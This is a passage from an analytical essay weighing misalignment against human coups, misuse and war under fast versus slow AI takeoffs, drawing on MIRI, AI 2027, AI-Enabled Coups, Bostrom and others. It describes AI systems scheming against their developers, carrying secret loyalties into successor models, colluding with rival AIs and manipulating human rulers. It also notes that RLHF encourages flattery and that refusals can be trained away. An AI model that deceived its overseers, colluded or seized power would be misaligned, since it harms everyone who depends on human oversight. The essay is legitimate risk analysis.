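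The premise also does not cover the years before takeoff. A six-week takeoff could follow a decade in which fairly capable AI was sold worldwide and people could have used it to make weapons or attack infrastructure. Someone who counts only the six weeks will give misuse a smaller share of the risk than someone who also counts the decade before.

A fast takeoff could also increase the danger from people. Faster research could produce new weapons, and a government that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack while it still could. Forethought's point about the lack of time for trial and error therefore applies beyond misalignment, because laws and treaties would also have to cope with decades of technical change in a few months. The premise would be easier to defend if it were limited to the claim that criminals outside the leading project will probably not get its best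 system in time.

### Aligning the system at the first attempt

MIRI says that engineers "grow" modern AI systems by designing a procedure that adjusts a neural network until it performs well. They often cannot explain why the finished network makes a particular choice. This leaves them with two problems, choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting a chosen goal into the system at all (inner alignment). MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and thinks the field is nowhere near solving it.

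MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people ended up wanting things that used to go along with this, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than as many descendants as possible. Once people could manufacture junk food, these desires no longer served the original purpose well. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar substitute goals, which match the intended ones during training but diverge from them when the system has more options.

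MIRI also argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training systems to give answers that people rate highly, encourages flattery and stops working when people cannot tell whether an answer is good. MIRI notes that in 2023 OpenAI admitted that its techniques would not work on superhuman systems and set up a team to find better ones, then disbanded the team ten months later. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that for decades most neural networks used a fragile component called the sigmoid, although a far simpler one, the ReLU, works much better. Simple solutions to alignment may exist too, but he expects people to be using the equivalent of sigmoids "on the first critical try."

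Other writers think alignment is quite likely to succeed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that people align an AI not much more capable than they are, and that each AI then builds a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. Each step resembles the one before, so methods that worked once might keep working. The blogger Bayesian Investor is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas they need, and thinks much of the remaining work is picking out the good ideas and combining them. The chance that the first attempt succeeds may be lower, because a hurried laboratory could choose badly among the ideas.

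Neither side has direct evidence about a system that could take over. MIRI's examples are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but better methods might not share their faults. The chain of successors relies on trust passing from each system to the next without weakening, but a small error in an early system could grow in later ones. People also need enough time to check each step, which a six-week takeoff may not allow.

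### What happens if alignment is easy

Suppose that a takeoff lasts six weeks, one project leads it and no outsider can interfere. Let *s* be the probability that the first attempt at alignment succeeds, and let *q* be the probability that something else causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose also that a misaligned leader always causes one. Then:

- The absolute risk from misalignment is 1 − *s*.
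- The absolute risk from everything else is *s* × *q*.

If the chance of avoiding a misalignment catastrophe (*s*) is 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from another cause once misalignment is avoided (*q*) is also 10%, then misalignment causes a catastrophe 90% of the time and everything else does so 1% of the time. Misalignment makes up about 99% of the total. If *s* is 95% instead, the figures are 5% and 9.5%, and misalignment makes up only about a third. The takeoff is equally fast and concentrated in both cases, so the conclusion that misalignment is the dominant risk also depends on the premise that alignment is difficult.

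The argument also works with a weaker premise than MIRI's. Misalignment is the larger danger whenever *s* is below 1/(1 + *q*). If *q* is 10%, the threshold is about 91%, so misalignment could be the largest risk even if alignment would probably succeed. If *q* is 50%, perhaps because the leader's owners are likely to abuse their power, the threshold falls to about 67%.

The table shows how much each premise depends on speed, concentration and difficult alignment.

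| Premise | Does it need a fast takeoff? | Does it need one leader? | Does it need difficult alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time to fix faults | Yes, unless developers hurry for other reasons | No, and a secure leader could slow down | No |
| Tests do not cover systems able to win | No, though speed widens the gap | No | No |
| The leader's system decides the outcome | Speed makes it much more likely | Yes | Yes, or the owners' goals decide it |
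| Others have too short a window | Yes | Yes, or rivals have similar systems | No, but it would stop others directing a stolen system |
| The first attempt at alignment probably fails | No, though less time makes failure more likely | No | Yes |

MIRI's conclusion doesn't depend on the whole argument, because MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to be fatal whoever builds it and however many projects are competing. MIRI would therefore still expect misalignment to be the main danger in many slower takeoffs with several leading projects. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* goes further, saying that having several powerful AIs would probably do little to prevent a later singleton and would make alignment much more difficult. People who hold this view need speed and concentration mainly to explain why the other risks are small.

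### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examines a different part of the argument. He asks what would have to happen for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe quickly, which he defines as within minutes to a couple of weeks, and lists six conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
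2. It either already has the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control, such as access to weapons or infrastructure.
5. Together, its knowledge and control make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

Luuk thinks the third condition is weakest when the missing knowledge is about the physical world. A superintelligence could think of good hypotheses much faster than people, but it would still have to test them. Chemists need days or weeks to synthesise a possible drug, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012.

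He illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent searches through hypotheses, most of which are useless. A number between 0 and 1 represents the agent's intelligence. It is the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would help, an agent with intelligence β picks a useful one with probability

β + (1 − β) × *r*

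A superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 is therefore never more than nine times as likely to choose well as a regular agent with β = 0.1, however rare the useful hypotheses are. When a test took one unit of time, as it might on a computer, the regular agent needed about 90 units on average to learn everything useful and the superintelligent agent about 10. When a test took 100 units, as a physical experiment might, the regular agent needed 8,753 units on average and the superintelligent agent 979.

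These results depend heavily on Luuk's assumptions. The limit of nine is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, and physical research takes roughly a hundred times as long because he made each physical test a hundred times as slow. The simulation assumes that a superintelligence cannot shorten its experiments, so it shows what would follow from that limit but provides no evidence about whether the limit is real. Luuk acknowledges that a better instrument could make later tests much faster.

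MIRI accepts that tests slow everyone down, and compares this to how a car a hundred times faster would not let you buy groceries a hundred times faster. But it notes that engineers who design space probes plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive, and it thinks a superintelligence would treat every problem this way. It also expects a superintelligence to favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which could run experiments much faster than human-sized equipment. Luuk and MIRI disagree about how much planning can replace testing, and faster computers would not settle that question.

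Luuk makes two exceptions. A system that already has enough knowledge can skip the third condition, for instance if a dangerous weapon already exists and the system only needs to get past its safeguards. Software is the other exception, because a system can test a computer network for weaknesses at computer speed. In both cases the fourth condition matters most, so he recommends safeguards that slow a system down, such as requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. In the simulation, adding ten slow approval steps to the digital case made the superintelligent agent take about five times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. The superintelligent agent had been wasting very little time, so the delays made up more of its total.

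His result counts more against the most sudden scenarios than against the five-premise argument. He calls anything that takes months slow, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff of several months fast. If a superintelligence needed four months of experiments before it could defeat humanity, Luuk's third condition would fail, but people might still have too little time to correct its goals. He also assumes the sixth condition, which involves misalignment, and gives no probabilities for any of the conditions.

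### Why the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

A list of conditions tempts people to estimate each one separately and multiply. If a forecaster gives each of six conditions a 60% chance, the product is less than 5%, and the fast catastrophe seems very unlikely. The multiplication is correct only if the conditions are independent, so that learning that one holds tells you nothing about the others. In general,

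P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Luuk's conditions are probably far from independent. If extra intelligence turns out to be extremely useful, a superintelligence is more likely both to learn what it needs quickly and to get past safeguards quickly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that extra intelligence is this useful, and that each condition has a 90% chance of holding if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. The average for each condition is still 60%, but the chance that all six hold is now about 27%, more than five times what it would be if they were independent.

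Multiplying all six probabilities is also a problem because some of the conditions are alternatives. A system that already has the knowledge it needs does not have to acquire it quickly. Luuk treats the fifth condition as a consequence of the earlier ones, so counting it as another uncertain step would lower the estimate for no reason.

The five premises of the misalignment argument are also connected. A shorter takeoff leaves less time to fix faults, widens the gap between the systems people test and the ones that could win, and gives the leader a better chance of a decisive advantage. But if the need for physical experiments holds a superintelligence to the pace of ordinary research for several years, its developers gain time, its rivals may catch up, and criminals have longer to act, which makes several of the premises less likely to be true at once.

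## The case that a concentrated takeoff makes human seizure of power just as large a risk

Suppose the laboratory in the six-week takeoff gets alignment right, so its system does what its owners tell it to do. No rival has a comparable system, so the few people who give the instructions hold a decisive strategic advantage. The takeoff is just as fast and concentrated, but the danger is now that these people could use the system to seize power.

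In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask whether a small group, or even one person, could take over a state using AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think this could happen even in established democracies, and that the people most likely to try are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Davidson calls the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. He adds that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the leading AI country and expand from there.

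A human seizure of power is misuse by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition. The usual claim links misuse to slow, distributed takeoffs, but it is about criminals and terrorists, who have to wait for a capability to reach them. A president or chief executive in charge of the leading project already has the capability, so the danger of this kind of misuse grows as AI becomes more concentrated, while the danger from criminals and terrorists grows as AI spreads.

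### How a few people could do without everyone else

Dictators still need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader could replace them all with AI systems loyal only to him. They worry most about armies, where drones and robots might obey one commander even if his orders were illegal. AI could also do the jobs of people who went on strike. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him take power, which would make him very hard to overthrow.

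A single leading project makes it easier for people to seize power. If one project supplies AI to the army, the police and the ministries, whoever runs it may be able to decide whom they all obey, while a plotter facing four suppliers would probably have to corrupt several. It is less clear that a fast takeoff helps. Competition could rush armies into using autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards, but nobody can build a robot army in six weeks. A loyal AI workforce seems a greater danger in the slow unipolar future, where the consortium has fifteen years to replace soldiers and officials.

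A plotter could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public while working for a small group. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk here. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with loyal AI could order it to build the same loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then build it into the next, until the army was using systems loyal to him. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but this doesn't prove that a hidden goal would survive many rounds of redesign.

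A fast takeoff greatly helps someone plotting to seize power. If AI designs a new generation every week, people will have little time to examine each one. A large lead also helps, because outside inspectors would be using AI much weaker than the systems they were inspecting.

Finally, the leaders could keep the strongest system to themselves, perhaps citing security. Millions of superintelligent copies could then work on a seizure of power while everyone else had something weaker. The copies could design weapons without human engineers, who might alert the public, or hack robots that the army already owned. The plotters might not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Speed and concentration both help this route to power more than the others. Once AI does most of the research, a small lead can grow quickly,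 for the same reason that Bostrom expects a large lead after the crossover.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine the three methods in a story set in 2030. The American government merges the country's leading AI work into one project under Dr Reeves, who gradually replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future AI systems secretly loyal to him. The army tests these systems rigorously and approves them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state. His AI is aligned with him throughout.

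### The two endings of AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast with two endings. In both, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and stays a few months ahead of a Chinese competitor. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

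In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing the lead. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The American and Chinese systems eventually make a deal with each other at humanity's expense, and around 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence is aligned, and the committee controls it. Some of the characters realise that whoever commands such a system could take over the world, and that someone could have given it a secret loyalty. The committee mostly behaves well, and the story ends in great prosperity under a world government led by the United States.

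The takeoff is about as fast in both endings. The slowdown adds months, but superintelligence still arrives within about a year of AI that can match the best programmers. Power is more concentrated in the good ending, because the government also gives OpenBrain much of its American rivals' computing power so that it can slow down. Alignment determines whether a machine or a committee rules, but it does not make the committee hold elections or share the wealth. With a more ambitious member on the committee, the same technical success could have ended like the story of Dr Reeves.

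The slowdown illustrates a problem for people whose main worry is misalignment. Giving one careful project a long lead gives it time to make its system safe, but also gives its leaders more power over everyone else. The slowdown is fiction, so it is not evidence of how often committees would behave well, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not present it as a plan to follow.

### Whether better alignment makes misuse more likely

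In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether developers of an AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work face an unavoidable dilemma. If they fail to align it, the AI may disempower humanity, and if they succeed, the people in charge of it may do so instead. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that the danger from the people in charge follows from the meaning of "aligned", because a completely aligned AI tries to do whatever its operators want.

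Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI aligned only with a company's board gives no weight to anyone else's interests, and the board can use it against other people. But an AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally takes all of those interests into account. An aligned AI therefore need not serve a dictator, although its developers have a strong incentive to align it with a smaller group.

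Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to take over, but not precisely enough for a plotter to rely on it. Conversely, a system could follow one catastrophic instruction and still be likely to turn against its owners later.

It also matters whether the AI's goals change when its owners' goals do. Suppose a company's directors want to sell software in January but want to rule the country by June. Under what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment, the AI keeps its January goals and is of little use for the coup. Under dynamic alignment, it adopts the new goals, which makes misuse more likely. But static alignment carries a greater risk of misalignment, because the AI would also keep its old goals if the directors had changed theirs for good reasons.

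None of this tells us what developers will do in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at existing techniques and conclude that several of them probably do make catastrophic misuse more likely:

- **Learning from feedback**, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model more helpful to whoever is using it. A small amount of further training can undo the refusals.
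- **Constitutional AI** uses another AI model to give the feedback. Its own developers acknowledged in 2022 that it makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".
- **Representation engineering** changes the patterns of activity inside a model. It can make the model more honest or less power-seeking, and it can also do the reverse.

Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it into ignoring its training, but changing its internal activity requires access that usually only the developer has. Most of the evidence about users comes from current language models and might not apply to far more capable systems. The case about developers is stronger because it assumes little more than that whoever can train a system to be good can probably retrain it to be something else.

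One possible defence is an AI that refuses to help with a coup and is capable enough to enforce its refusal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this seriously, but they doubt that people will want to buy an assistant that resists them. It also conflicts with corrigibility, the aim of building AI that lets people correct it. The owner of a corrigible system could change its goals to conquest, but if an AI blocks such changes, nobody can repair it if its values turn out to be wrong. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* objected to AI with fixed good values for this reason, and would accept only AI that people can adjust. It may be possible to reduce the conflict, for instance by requiring several independent people to approve any change.

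Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the tradeoff is real but depends on which techniques developers choose and who controls them. They suggest more work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and under attack, and on ways of limiting the harm an AI can do without giving its owners finer control of its goals. Other measures may reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as easing the race between developers, requiring outsiders to assess a system before its release, and clarifying who is liable for the harm it does. Even if alignment did increase misuse, they say, it might still be worth pursuing, depending on how much it reduced the risk from misalignment.

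They also think society can do more about misuse than about a sudden AI takeover. Laws will not stop an AI that can overpower everyone and tries to, but whether a person uses AI to seize power depends on who has access, who is watching and what other people do.

### Whether a human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI

The comparison so far has been about probability, but some people who accept that a seizure of power by humans is quite likely think it would be far less bad than an AI takeover. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. He argues that developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can monitor them more closely than humans were ever monitored during their evolution or in society. He also argues that someone willing to take over the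 world is likely to be much worse than the average person, and may be vengeful or sadistic.

He accepts that an AI that seized power would also be worse than the average AI, because its training must have failed somewhere. But developers try to teach an AI both to accept human control and to have good values, and they might fail at the first while mostly succeeding at the second. His main doubt is about future training. If most of it rewards AI for completing tasks in automated environments, it may produce systems that are productive and determined but not particularly kind.

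Several participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed. One pointed out that neural networks often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and argued that a misaligned AI would be much more likely than a human to cause extinction. Almost nobody wants to rule an empty planet, and a terrible regime might end as long as people are alive. Another answered that every ruler so far has needed other people. Hitler had to keep some people on his side, but a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable machines might kill most of the population.

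The point about extinction is a strong reason to prefer the human ruler, since it holds even if he is unkind. But there is less hope that his regime would end than there was with past dictators, because AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise turn against him. The two risks therefore look more alike if catastrophe means that most people permanently lose any say in the future than if it means extinction.

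### When a coup lets the AI escape

Davidson argued that work on preventing coups would be valuable even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do this work. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected that if an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future, a human takeover would then destroy only 10% of it. If the human takeover also ended the race between developers, and with it most of the danger from misaligned AI, it would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

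A reply pointed out that a coup would leave its leader in charge mostly in cases where the risk of an AI takeover was already low. Most people would oppose the leader, so he could not easily use them to supervise his AI and would have to trust it with the weapons. If the AI gave the power back to him, alignment had probably gone well. Suppose the takeover risk is 30% on average but only 5% in the cases where a coup succeeds and leaves its leader in charge. The coup then reduces the future's value by 10% but prevents an expected loss of at most 5%.

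Attempts that went wrong would count as well. A misaligned AI could encourage an ambitious general, help him take the capital, and remove him once it no longer needed him. Another commenter argued that even after a coup that seemed to succeed, an AI might go on using the new ruler for years while he believed he was in charge. A participant conceded this in reply and said that whether it would be a human or an AI takeover was a matter of definition. It is probably best to classify it by who ends up in control, which makes it an AI takeover. Even so, it would not have happened without the human attempt, so preventing coups would reduce misalignment risk too.

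### Whether checks would hold

Safeguards might stop a plot inside the leading project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures including audits for secret loyalties, openness about what the AI can do, and security against insiders who tamper with its training. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these checks on the way to seizing power. But he could not remove all of them alone, and he might never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. Leaders who don't know which of them will come out ahead also have a reason to agree on strong checks in advance.

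In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader asked why a laboratory should ever make a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual refusals, since anyone who got hold of it could ask for help with a coup. The respondent agreed that laboratories could plausibly do without such models for everyday internal work and make one only when a particular test required it. This restriction would be a small burden, but it has to be in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup.

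The other checks also need time. Audits take weeks, and courts and legislatures usually take longer. In a six-week takeoff, a new kind of AI might be working for the project's leaders before anyone outside the project knew it existed. In a fifteen-year takeoff, auditors and courts would have many chances to intervene, though a patient leader would also have time to appoint friendly auditors and judges.

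Fear of a coup could lead to better checks against one, but it can also make things worse. Simeon, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a developer who worries mainly about misuse, and who thinks itself the most ethical competitor, will conclude that it ought to race. Racing leaves less time for alignment and could make the takeoff more concentrated. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* warned that cynical leaders might respond to the report by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories.

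### How likely alignment has to be

Human seizure of power can be as large a risk as misalignment only if alignment is reasonably likely to succeed. Suppose again that a misaligned leading system always causes a catastrophe. If alignment succeeds 80% of the time, the two risks are equal if the people who control an obedient system use it to seize power 25% of the time. If alignment succeeds only half the time, the risks are equal only if every obedient system is used in a coup, and at lower success rates misalignment is always the larger risk. If alignment is as unlikely to succeed as MIRI believes, there is almost no chance that anyone will control a system they could use to seize power.

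A commenter made much the same objection to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists AI-enabled autocracies alongside AI takeover among the challenges ahead. The commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% and argued that the other challenges matter only if humans keep control. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the paper with William MacAskill, replied by comparing someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If the work is equally easy and equally neglected, preventing a takeover is sixty times as important to the first person as to the second. But everything else is still about 40% as important to the first person, who sees a 40% chance of no takeover where the second sees 99%. Someone pessimistic about alignment has good reason to put misalignment first, but much less reason to ignore coups.

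A misaligned system also might not always cause a catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misaligned AI is dangerous, but they note that systems with limited goals, or with a mixture of competing habits, might be less inclined to seize power. Suppose alignment succeeds half the time, misaligned systems take over in 40% of cases, and people with an obedient system seize power in 40% of cases. Each source then causes a catastrophe 20% of the time. Nobody has good evidence for either 40% figure. Many leaders have given up power when they had to, but none of them had an army that never disobeyed and could have kept them in power.

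Concentration therefore favours whoever controls the leading system, and whether that is likely to be an AI or a person depends on how hard alignment is. A fast takeoff makes misalignment more likely because it leaves less time to correct faults, but it also weakens the checks on the people in charge. In the slow unipolar future, where the consortium has time to get alignment right, human seizure of power could well be the largest risk.

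## The case that a slow, distributed takeoff raises the share of misuse and war

In the slow unipolar future, the consortium's leaders are the people most able to abuse AI. If dozens of firms and governments share the lead, no single group can easily take over, but many more people have access to dangerous AI. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, a terrorist group that needs a year to build a weapon has plenty of time to finish it, and rival states have more time to fear, sabotage and attack one another.

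The misuse argument depends on how long the exposure window lasts, from when AI can first help people cause a catastrophe until someone can reliably stop them from using it that way.

### How the risk adds up over time

Suppose that in each year of the window, if no catastrophe has happened yet, there is a 2% chance of one from misuse. The figure is invented. The chance of getting through one year safely is 98%, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in a window of *T* years is

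1 − 0.98ᵀ

This comes to about 1% over six months and about 18% over ten years. At lower annual rates, the risk over ten years is still about twenty times the risk over six months, because the period is twenty times as long. At 0.02% a year, for example, the totals are 0.2% and 0.01%.

These are absolute risks, so their effect on misuse's share depends on the other sources of risk. If the risk from misalignment is 20% in both takeoffs, misuse makes up about 5% of the two risks combined in the short takeoff and about 47% in the long one.

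The yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant for ten years. It could grow as AI gets cheaper and more people learn to use it, or shrink as governments and companies improve their defences.

| Yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe | Total over six months | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 1% | 18% |
| Starts at 2% and grows by a quarter each year | 1% | 50% |
| Starts at 2% and shrinks by a quarter each year | 1% | 7% |

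Better defences cut the ten-year total from 18% to 7%, but they could never bring it below 1%, because the first six months carry the same 1% risk as the fast takeoff. The slow takeoff can carry less misuse risk than the fast one only if the two differ in some other way.

If AI improves slowly, people may see each dangerous capability coming and prepare for it, so the yearly chance could start much lower than in a fast takeoff. Ten years would be safer than six months only if that chance were below about 0.1%, a twentieth of the fast-takeoff rate.

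The fast takeoff might also be more dangerous per month, if it produces the same dangerous inventions as the slow one, but all at once. Its yearly risk would have to be about 33% to match the slow takeoff's total of 18%. We should expect a rate that high if the danger comes from the number of new inventions and hardly at all from the passage of time.

The calculation also covers only the period before the takeoff ends. That makes sense if a superintelligence, or whoever controls it, then prevents misuse, or if a misaligned system has taken over and criminals no longer matter. But if several groups have superintelligence after six months and nobody polices how they use it, misuse can continue, and the fast takeoff has only given criminals better tools sooner. The slow takeoff would then probably be safer over the same ten years.

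### Why the number of people with access matters

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, but none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we owe this more to luck than to care. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from everyday life, and he expects that people would have destroyed many cities for revenge, for money, or to see what would happen.

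The people who would do this are what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, those who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. If *n* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them wants to is

1 − 0.999999ⁿ

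This probability is 0.1% for a thousand people, about 10% for a hundred thousand, about 63% for a million, and almost 100% for ten million. Spreading a capability from a thousand people to a million can therefore raise it far more than waiting another few years.

This arithmetic overstates the danger if people with the necessary skills are less likely than average to want mass murder, or if the police watch them more closely. People who want to cause a catastrophe may also fail. But Bostrom notes that two organised groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, sought nuclear and biological weapons.

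The more harm each attacker can do, the fewer need to succeed to destroy civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could produce a disease that killed billions after a single release, he thinks someone would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. His examples of mass destruction by individuals or small groups are nuclear and biological weapons, not AI, but his argument becomes more pressing to the extent that AI lets untrained people do what used to require experts.

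Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies would at first need specialised equipment and training, so closer screening of staff in a small number of laboratories could make a real difference for a few years. Reducing the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe would help much less. He estimates that halving it might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether destroying civilisation would take one attacker or thousands.

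Bostrom concludes that protecting a vulnerable world in general would require policing that can stop almost any individual and a global authority that can restrain states, neither of which exists now. He illustrates the first with a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors, and calculates that at $140 per person per year it would cost less than 1% of world output. On this argument, a single dominant superpower could also serve as the global authority. Bostrom accepts that such powers could help despots and leaves open whether they would be worth it. A concentrated takeoff would make them easier to create, but it would also increase the danger that whoever held them would seize control permanently.

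Bostrom treats the existence of a black ball as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. He sets a lower bar for disaster than most writers on misalignment. He counts an event as devastating civilisation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for more than a decade. A forecaster who uses this bar for misuse but human extinction for misalignment will overstate misuse's share of the risk.

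### Whether slow diffusion gives defenders enough time

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow change is mostly good news. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise work and train people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but think companies will still need a long time to turn them into products and change how people work.

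Narayanan and Kapoor do not think developers can prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests. When someone asks for a persuasive email, the model lacks the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or for tricking an employee into revealing a password. They would put most of the effort into email filters, safer browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of dangerous materials. They also point out that defenders can use AI. Google, for example, added language models to tools that search open-source software for faults, so programmers can fix the faults before criminals exploit them.

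They call this approach resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent harm where it can and recover where it can't. If it works, the yearly chance in the exposure calculation starts low and keeps falling.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject the 2% figure. They argue that nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that guesses often differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to any particular total, but a weaker one to the comparison between ten years and six months, which holds for any small rate that is the same in both takeoffs. However, Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons to think the rate would differ.

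Slow adoption alone is not one of them. A criminal can use a new model without first reorganising a company. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and the economy, while their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

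Slow adoption may help attackers, because a hospital that takes ten years to start using AI in its ordinary work may take nearly as long to use it to protect its computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and face real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They also think the models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access would delay attackers by only a few months. They want governments to use any such delay to strengthen defences. They give no measurements of how much AI now helps attackers with computer intrusions or biological weapons.

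Their main evidence is the history of computer security. In the internet's early years, self-spreading malware caused billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with safer operating systems, faster patches and payments to people who reported bugs. Automated tools that find bugs on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and are now used mainly for defense. The danger rose sharply and then fell without any general ban on computers or these tools.

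Whether this history carries over depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Computer networks can survive thousands of attacks, and defenders learn from each one, but a disease that kills billions after one release would give them no chance to learn first. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that making a biological weapon still takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, even if AI supplies the information. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in it. If the practical steps of making a weapon stay difficult, a slow takeoff gives governments years to make them harder, but if they become easy, the defences would have to work every time.

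Defenders also have to use the extra time a slow takeoff gives them. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and say it has so far taken little concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the debate support. Ten years of warning would help much less if the government waited until the ninth year to act.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues more broadly that a transformation can be slow and still be completely different from earlier ones, so gradual effects do not make AI like electricity. If that is right, our success in adapting to past inventions is weaker evidence about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

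They think widespread social harms, such as growing inequality and democratic decline, deserve far more attention than catastrophes. They also leave military AI out of their argument, so even if they are right about criminals and terrorists, a slow takeoff could still lead to war.

### War between near-equal powers

A president who orders a first strike may have quite ordinary motives, unlike a terrorist who wants to destroy a city, whose motives are very unusual. Bostrom describes a world in which the side that attacks first survives more or less unharmed and the other is destroyed, so ordinary leaders might attack out of fear that their rivals would do so first. He lists AI among the technologies that could produce such a world, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI that can find hidden submarines shows one way it could happen.

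This was a problem early in the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but Bostrom reports that the two superpowers did not both have reasonably secure means of striking back until the mid-1960s. Before then, American planners were much more inclined to strike first in a crisis. Missiles on submarines made the standoff much more stable, because nobody expected to be able to destroy all the submarines at once.

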